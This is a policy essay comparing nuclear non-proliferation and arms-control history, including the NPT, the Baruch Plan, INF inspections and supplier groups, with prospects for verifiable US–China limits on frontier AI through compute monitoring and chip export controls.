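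More recent work is also pessimistic. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that great-power competition is eroding the whole system. However, no additional country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea, and Gibbons and Herzog themselves think it unlikely that Russia or China wants more nuclear-armed states. So far, great-power competition has done more to weaken inspections than to spread nuclear weapons. Other scholars, including O'Mahoney, argue that disputes can strengthen the NPT.

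AI followers already have competing suppliers, though the competition is uneven. China would struggle to replace American chips on a large scale, because it has a small share of the world's AI compute and its own companies want the chips it makes. So a follower that needs a very large training cluster still has strong reasons to accept American conditions.

Capable models are much easier to obtain. A government that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one and run it on its own computers. This weakens American leverage without giving Beijing an equal amount, because China cannot take back weights it has already published. It can only withhold later versions and other goods, such as investment. If both countries wanted to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, they would have to agree not to publish models that have it.

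### The objection to a closed club

Many governments would see joint pressure as an attempt by the United States and China to protect their own advantage. India has described the NPT as "nuclear apartheid", and frustration with the five recognised nuclear powers helped produce the 2017 ban treaty. Gavin's argument that Washington acted mainly to preserve its own freedom of action gives critics some support.

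Defenders of the NPT reply that its other members got civilian technology, some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs and, in many cases, a superpower's protection. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that states had to give up their nuclear ambitions to get that protection. The exchange was probably worthwhile for a country like Indonesia, which wanted power stations and had little use for a bomb.

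An AI agreement would have to offer benefits that members could rely on. A government that gave up frontier AI in return for access to an American model could lose that access in a trade dispute with the next American president. The more often a leading power threatened to cut off access, the more reason other members would have to build their own systems. Long-term supply contracts and computers on members' own territory would reduce this risk, but they would also leave the leading power with less to withhold if a member broke its promises.

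## What would lead rival leaders to limit themselves, and could they check each other?

The United States and the Soviet Union could press weaker states to give up the bomb, but no one could press them to limit their own weapons. They would do so only if both preferred a limit to an arms race and each could tell whether the other was complying. The United States and China are in much the same position over AI. The NPT let the nuclear powers keep building weapons, so the relevant evidence comes from agreements that rivals made, or failed to make, with each other.

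### The offer Moscow refused

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations. The offer adapted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American government study that Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as relying more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment. An international body would control the raw materials for bombs and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto.

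The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should go first. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the American plan required other countries to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually disarm. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had its bombs. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

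The American lead was one of several obstacles to international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. As Hatz summarises their account, early support faded because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and might have refused any offer that required him to stop it.

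Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND expect rivals to reject an AI proposal that seems to lock in the leader's advantage. Even equal cuts could look that way. If the United States and China each halved their AI compute, the United States would still have about seven times as much, by Epoch AI's estimates. A common ceiling on the size of training runs would take more from the leading country, so Beijing would probably like it better than equal cuts, and Washington would probably like it less.

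### When neither side can win

By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Extra missiles added little to that ability, and missile defences threatened to set off another round of building. That year the two countries limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and froze the number of their missile launchers in the SALT I agreement.

Rival leaders could agree to limits without sharing the same motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration combined several of them in the 1972 treaty. A government can therefore want a limit partly because it restricts something its rival does well.

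It is unclear whether AI puts the leaders in a similar position. Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, doubts that it necessarily does. His *Proving the Negative* (2026) argues that the two countries could both want advance warning of each other's largest training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected a lasting and decisive lead would have no reason to give it up.

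A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these expectations. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing, while in a controlled race the two sides divide the 100. An uncontrolled race also carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would reduce each side's payoff by 200.

Suppose two sides are racing for a prize valued at 100, with a 10% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 200 and neither wins the prize. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning when there is no disaster, it can expect 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 52 from racing, while the other side can expect −2. The leader would refuse an equal split of the prize, but both sides would do better with a 60–40 split in the leader's favor than by racing. If the chance of disaster were 20%, the leader could expect only 24 from racing and would prefer even an equal split.

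But suppose each side believes it has the 80% chance. Racing at the lower risk then looks worth 52 to each, and no division of 100 can give both more than that. Overconfidence on both sides can thus prevent an agreement that a realistic view of the odds would allow.

Two chapters in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) bear on how much a country would gain by winning an AI race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or completely block a nuclear attack. If he is right, the winner would still be vulnerable to the loser, and winning would be worth less. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected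 its rival to make a decisive breakthrough might still attack first or refuse any limit.

Mutual vulnerability is also hard to create on purpose. Mueller points out that nuclear vulnerability came mainly from the physics of missile defence, and that neither superpower wanted to be vulnerable to the other. Shared danger from AI itself may be a better basis for restraint, because an uncontrollable system or a terrorist with a powerful model could hurt both countries. But each government would have to find the danger credible, and experts still disagree about it.

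### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to find terms that leave both better off, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is because inspections that would prove a country's honesty could also reveal its military weaknesses. For example, a visit to confirm that a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. They think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

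An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions at once. In a simplified version of their model, let *x* be how open a country is to inspection, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). At full openness, inspectors would catch a violation with probability *d* and would also learn secrets worth *h* to their own side. Let *p* be the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and *v* the value of the agreement to the inspecting side. The two conditions are:

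*d* × *x* ≥ *p* (open enough to expose cheating)

*h* × *x* ≤ *v* (closed enough to be safe)

If the second condition fails, the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement.

Suppose a country that cheats gains 6 if nobody notices and loses 4 if caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60%, so *p* = 0.6. If *d* = 1, the country must be at least 60% open. If *v* = 3 and *h* = 4, it can safely be up to 75% open, so any level from 60% to 75% works. But if inspections reveal more, so that *h* = 6, the safe maximum falls to 50%. No level of openness then meets both conditions, even if both governments want the agreement and neither plans to cheat.

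If inspections revealed nothing beyond whether a country was complying, Coe and Vaynman's model would always allow an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch closely enough to catch any violation at once. In the model, then, the size of the prize from AI would not by itself stop countries from accepting limits, although people often argue that it would.

How closely a country must be monitored also depends on its skill with the technology and on what the limit is. A skilled country can cheat quickly, so its rival needs a higher chance of catching it. The leaders in AI are the most skilled at it, so they would need the closest monitoring. Coe and Vaynman also argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement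 that let both countries keep strong models should need less monitoring than one that left them with none.

### What inspectors would have seen

Iraq faced this trade-off. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. If a country refused to open an AI laboratory to inspectors, it would be similarly unclear whether it was hiding a violation or protecting other secrets.

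Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how weak its own forces were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the most encouraging case. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. Changing the method of inspection made an agreement possible. The later version allowed inspectors into only one production site on each side, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

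Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That shows the cases were important, but not how often this trade-off prevents an agreement. They chose the cases themselves, and distrust or domestic politics might have been enough to make some of the talks fail.

### The "dead zone"

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) focus on two features in *Dual Use Deception*. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one, usually a civilian use from a military one in their study. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they will learn more secrets by doing so if integration is high.

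In the simplified model, distinguishability raises *d* and integration raises *h*. The table keeps *p* = 0.6 and *v* = 3, and sets *d* at 1 or 0.75 and *h* at 3 or 4. All these numbers are again invented.

| Technology | Example | Openness needed | Openness that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range missiles in silos | At least 60% | Up to 100% |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Uranium enrichment | At least 80% | Up to 100% |
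| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships | At least 60% | Up to 75% |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Cyber weapons | At least 80% | Up to 75% |

No level of openness works in the last row, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. In practice, though, countries can often monitor missile silos and warships by satellite or through spies, without inspections. The second row helps explain why so many countries accepted nuclear inspectors. A uranium plant looks much the same whether it supplies power stations or bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft.

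Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, five of which were in the dead zone at some point: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology after 1970. The only agreement reached on any of these five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective means of verification. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon.

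Long-range military and civilian rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, both kinds of rocket used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change with much of the success of SALT I, whereas Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites. For AI, the first explanation suggests prioritising ways to make the forbidden activity easier to recognise, while the second suggests prioritising better instruments to detect it.

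AI was not one of the 24 technologies, because the study left out technologies that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still conclude that AI belongs in the dead zone. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and AI is spreading through so much of the economy and the armed forces that this access could expose almost anything.

This argument works best against a ban on military AI. A limit on frontier training would apply to any training run above a certain size, whether it was for an army or a chatbot company. Daley places large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Thousands of chips need a building, power and cooling, which are hard to hide, but the same cluster may also serve customers, spies and generals. An agreement on training would therefore reduce the detection problem but leave most of the secrecy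 problem.

### A cartel of states and companies

In a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe accept that governments cannot control AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies would keep weapons that use AI recognisably different from civilian products. Members might put a digital mark in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, or require explanations of the systems' decisions that people can audit. Countries that wanted military AI from a member would have to follow the same standards.

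Companies might join for commercial reasons, because governments are valuable customers and could buy only from members. Vaynman and Volpe cite the American chemical industry, which supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

They acknowledge that a secret advantage would have to be small and short-lived, that the first country to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals, and that the rules must not expose important company secrets. The first two conditions are close to Daley's condition that neither side expects a lasting lead.

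The proposal would do little to slow frontier development, since members could keep building more capable models, but it might make later agreements on particular weapons easier to verify. The silo precedent is weaker than it looks, because the superpowers moved their missiles into silos to protect them from attack, and the benefit to arms control was a side effect. Members would have no similar military reason to adopt a mark whose only purpose was to reassure a rival.

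### How states could check compliance

Mauricio Baker, an AI policy researcher, is more optimistic. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker compares how verification worked in three types of nuclear agreement with the problem of monitoring AI development that uses thousands of chips. Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to levels that nuclear negotiators were able to handle, provided governments prepare in advance.

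*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to set out what that preparation might involve. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared uses of large-scale compute were accurately described, and that it had no undeclared ones. The rule they were checking might limit the size of a training run or require safety tests before a model's release.

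They describe six methods, or "layers", which are meant to be independent enough that each could catch what another missed.

| Layer | What it would check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip has run | Basic versions exist; treaty use needs research and perhaps new chips |
| Devices on network cables | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Needs research, though some versions could fit existing chips |
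| Sensors such as power meters | Whether physical traces match the declared amount of computing | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and undeclared projects | Already in use; other countries may not trust the findings |

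The three methods that rely on people could begin with little preparation but offer uncertain assurance. The three technical methods could eventually offer more, but Baker and colleagues say they need substantial progress before they could work against a government determined to cheat. Encouragingly, they found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but nobody has yet built many of these answers or tested them under pressure.

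*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar view of the hardware. It rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one dataset, but only where the operator cooperates. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature.

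Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so even a programme that started now would not finish before 2032. A treaty signed sooner would have to rely mainly on people, records, buildings and electricity meters. Ansari also argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard IAEA inspectors already use.

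All of this would help only if inspectors could check compliance without learning secrets. In the simplified model, this means lowering *h* without lowering *d*, as the sensor in the 1987 missile treaty did. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which each party could inspect code before it ran on the others' private data. The participants were friendly, though, and a hostile intelligence service would be a much harder test.

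### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and never reached agreement. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

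Daley, who retells the episode as a warning for AI, stresses that neither number came from a technical calculation. Scientists could estimate how likely a given number of visits was to catch a violation, but not how much risk a government should accept. Opponents of a ban could always point to the conditions in which cheating would be easiest and call the whole agreement unverifiable.

An AI agreement would create many more opportunities for this kind of dispute. Negotiators would have to decide the smallest undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what certainty they must detect it, and how often to revise that threshold. Objections would come both from people who had found real defects and from people who did not want any agreement.

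Better technology might not settle the matter either. Daley describes a loop in which a country that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and those doubts lead the other country to demand more access. AI could make the loop worse by helping analysts infer more from harmless-looking records, such as those showing how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. A cautious government would also have to consider what future systems might extract from data it hands over today.

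Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors would collect only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected country could verify what the inspectors collected and kept. Nobody has yet shown that this works for frontier AI against a hostile state. Daley also wants the two sides to test candidate methods together before settling negotiating positions.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay by Panda with James McKeon (2026), draws similar lessons from nuclear history. It separates two tasks that writers on AI often confuse. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, whereas arms control lets rivals check that each is keeping to limits on its weapons. Arms control methods have ranged from intrusive visits under the INF Treaty to remote sensors for the test ban. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.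 They urge experts to settle definitions and do the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely.

There is a good precedent for rivals testing verification methods together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. Improved relations under Mikhail Gorbachev also helped, but the experiment gave both governments shared evidence about a method they had argued over for years.

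### Where the talks stand

Bad relations do not rule out an agreement. Countries have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. There is also some support from industry. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

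After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be. China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither phrase is specific enough for inspectors to measure compliance.

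Britain is trying a broader approach. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue in 2027 while it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The independent checks would be the hardest part to negotiate, because governments would have to decide who carries them out and what those people may see.

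The incident channel is the most useful of these steps so far, because it could grow into the kind of warning arrangement Daley describes. Each country might first report serious accidents and later give notice of its largest training runs. Reports alone would not show whether a country had left something out. A joint trial of monitoring equipment at one data centre in each country would begin to address that problem, and neither government would have to slow its AI development to take part.

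## Can control of chips do what control of fissile material did?

Rival leaders need each other's consent to agree on weapons limits, but a supplier can restrict buyers without their consent by refusing to sell. The most important supplies for nuclear weapons were fissile materials (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) and the equipment to make them. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is advanced chips. American export controls have helped keep China's computing power far below America's, so chips can act as a chokepoint, at least for some years. Turning that control into an agreement is harder, because the chip controls don't support a treaty, whereas nuclear supply rules supported one that most buyers had joined.

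### Why bomb material is hard to get

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody can mine either. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the used fuel. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share to at least 20% before the uranium counts as highly enriched. Reactors, separation plants and the older type of enrichment plant are large, expensive and visible.

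Newer enrichment plants, which use fast-spinning machines called gas centrifuges, are easier to hide. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build centrifuges. Most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. As the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains, that means 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors can therefore compare a country's records with a fixed number.

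AI has no such number, because the computing power needed to stay at the frontier keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous as it was in 1970, but a stock of chips that would have put a country at the frontier two years ago now leaves it far behind.

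### The suppliers' lists

The NPT allows exporters to supply nuclear equipment only where inspection applies, but it does not list the equipment. In 1971 a group of suppliers formed the Zangger Committee to draw up a list. This "trigger list" named items that a state outside the treaty could import only if it accepted IAEA safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

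India's 1974 test, which used imported civilian technology, showed how weak these rules were. France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and did not belong to the committee, so the United States brought it into a new body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. French diplomats had warned that denying exports to unstable countries was "dangerous ground", but they changed their minds after Henry Kissinger gave them assurances, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*.

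The new group lengthened the list, applied its rules to every importing state and published them in 1978. The largest remaining gap was that a buyer could accept inspection of an imported reactor while keeping inspectors out of plants it had built itself. The United States stopped exporting on those terms in 1978, but the group did not follow until 1992.

### Why reactors rarely led to bombs

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller found little sign that civilian nuclear power had spread nuclear weapons. Many experts had expected it to, because it trains scientists and produces plutonium. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. With reactors under construction also counted, the figures were 0.51% for countries with a reactor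 and 0.20% for those without, but most of that gap disappeared after Miller accounted for wealth and industrial capacity.

The individual histories also count against the fear that nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons. Twenty-eight countries had power reactors, finished or under construction, and never pursued a weapon. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began a weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Energy programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons alongside an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight that pursued them without one.

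Weapons programmes are so rare that these comparisons could miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. Matthew Fuhrmann had found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to seek weapons. His finding is compatible with Miller's because more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor.

Miller offers two explanations for the weak link. A country that buys reactors gives foreign intelligence agencies purchases, sites and scientists to watch, and usually has to admit inspectors. It also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

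In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. But much of suppliers' leverage came from what they continued to sell, because countries that depended on imported fuel had a reason to keep their promises. Losing a supplier gave a country a reason to manage without one. After Canada cut off nuclear cooperation over India's 1974 nuclear test, India completed a Canadian-designed power reactor largely by itself.

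### The Khan network

The worst failure of the supply controls began with the theft of centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took them home from the Netherlands, where he had worked in the early 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company. Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for its bomb. Khan and a network of foreign businesspeople later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network relied on workshops and trading companies in several countries, some with weak export controls. It collapsed after the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003.

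Khan's customers could go to sellers outside the suppliers' group for the means of making bomb material, so they did not have to buy the material itself. Even so, Libya never got a working enrichment plant, which suggests that designs and parts were not enough without skilled people.

An equivalent network for AI would have to sell the means of making chips, which would be much harder. Ordinary precision workshops can make many centrifuge parts from drawings, but only one company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it also has to help keep them running. Finished chips would be easier to traffic because they are small, valuable and useful to anyone with a data centre.

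### From design to data centre

Making and deploying AI chips takes six main steps, some of which depend on only one or a few firms. The table's entries on China are based on a September 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

| Step | What it involves | Firms that matter most | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Planning the circuits | Nvidia, then a handful of others, including Google, AMD and Amazon | Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia |
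| Lithography machines | Printing circuit patterns on silicon with light | One for the most advanced machines: ASML (Netherlands) | Cannot buy those machines, and unlikely to make its own until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | Building the circuits on silicon wafers | One for almost all leading AI chips: TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Advanced memory | Stacking memory that feeds data to the processor | Three: SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) | CXMT is expanding fast, but Chinese memory is two generations behind |
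| Assembly | Joining processors and memory in one package | TSMC, plus a few contractors | Huawei needs better assembly for most of its planned gains |
| Data centre | Connecting, powering and cooling the chips | Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute | Abundant electricity but too few chips |

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, shows what a frontier data centre now requires. SpaceXAI owns the site's chips and shares them with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* imply at least 440,000 Nvidia chips. The site has cost an estimated $35.8 billion and can supply about 946 megawatts to its computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

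A site like this is at least as conspicuous as a reactor, but a small share of its chips could still matter. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, was trained on about 25,000 chips. Each was about a third as powerful as Nvidia's H100, so they equalled roughly 8,000 H100s. One per cent of Colossus 2 now equals about 11,000 H100s. An inspector who could account for 99% of its chips might therefore miss enough to train what was a frontier model three years ago.

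### What the controls have achieved

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later and extended them to advanced memory in December 2024. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, added their own controls.

China now has far less computing power than it would probably have bought without export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its expected output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million and less than the computing power of a single xAI data center, Colossus 2.

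Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images of its cooling equipment and chip sales data to estimate in November 2026 that it runs about 113,000 Huawei chips. Together they have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's. Given the uncertainty Cottier and Bye report, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Cheap electricity has not made up for weak chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Horinger has about 170 megawatts of electrical capacity for computing, 18% of Colossus 2's.

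Horinger would still have roughly matched the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024. By that measure, the controls have left China about two years behind, a long delay in AI, though it would be short in nuclear proliferation.

Not all of this gap is due to the controls, because China's chip industry was already behind in 2022. A better test of their effect is how much computing power China would have imported without them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so three million of them would also provide more than three times the processing power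 of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

Some chips also get past the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

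Chinese companies can use chips without possessing them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, rented foreign chips give China slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make this year.

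Nobody accounts for chips the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless it requires something like identity checks on customers. Estimates based on cooling towers range from 3% to 13%, which is too wide for a nuclear inspector to accept.

### Controls without a treaty

Most countries that bought nuclear technology had promised in the NPT not to build weapons. The supply rules helped hold them to that promise, and a buyer that accepted inspection could expect to keep buying. China has made no such promise about AI, and the chip controls do not require one. China could not become entitled to the chips by accepting any limit or inspection.

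The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and shared its aim of keeping nuclear weapons from third countries. The chip controls are closer to the Cold War's Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union had no reason to help CoCom succeed, because CoCom was meant to preserve a military advantage over it.

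If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits, the same chokepoints could help enforce a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", modelled partly on the NPT, that would use chip registries, licences and production caps to stop training runs above a set size. The paper does not assume that the political will already exists, and without it the proposal would amount to a stricter version of the present controls.

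### Bargaining power or a push towards independence?

China still wants the chips that the controls deny it. Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips when they can get them, partly because Huawei's software is less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Memory is another constraint. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made advanced memory alone, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

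An offer of chips in return for verified limits could therefore be worth a lot to Beijing. But the United States has not made one, and its politicians are divided between two policies that would both waste this leverage. Scott wants to lock the door to China and throw away "the key", which would leave the United States with nothing to offer. Selling H200s for revenue would supply the chips without requiring any restraint in return.

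A wide lead could also make the United States less willing to bargain, as in the earlier example of a race for a divided prize. So the controls may make an agreement more attractive to China but less attractive to the United States.

But evidence is growing that China is learning to do without American chips. Chinese-made chips have started to run popular models for users and train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, as Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China is so strong, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

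Epoch AI describes how export controls could speed up Huawei's chip development. Because Nvidia's chips are scarce, Chinese developers have to use Huawei's. Their work exposes faults, and Huawei fixes them and learns what its next chip needs. If Nvidia's chips had been freely available, the developers would have had much less reason to put up with the faults.

Some of the evidence deserves caution. DeepSeek's failed attempt at training suggests that Huawei's chips can run a finished model more easily than they can train a frontier one. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible. A smaller chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, reported beating the H200, but only on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200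 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the controls, so it would have spent heavily on chips anyway.

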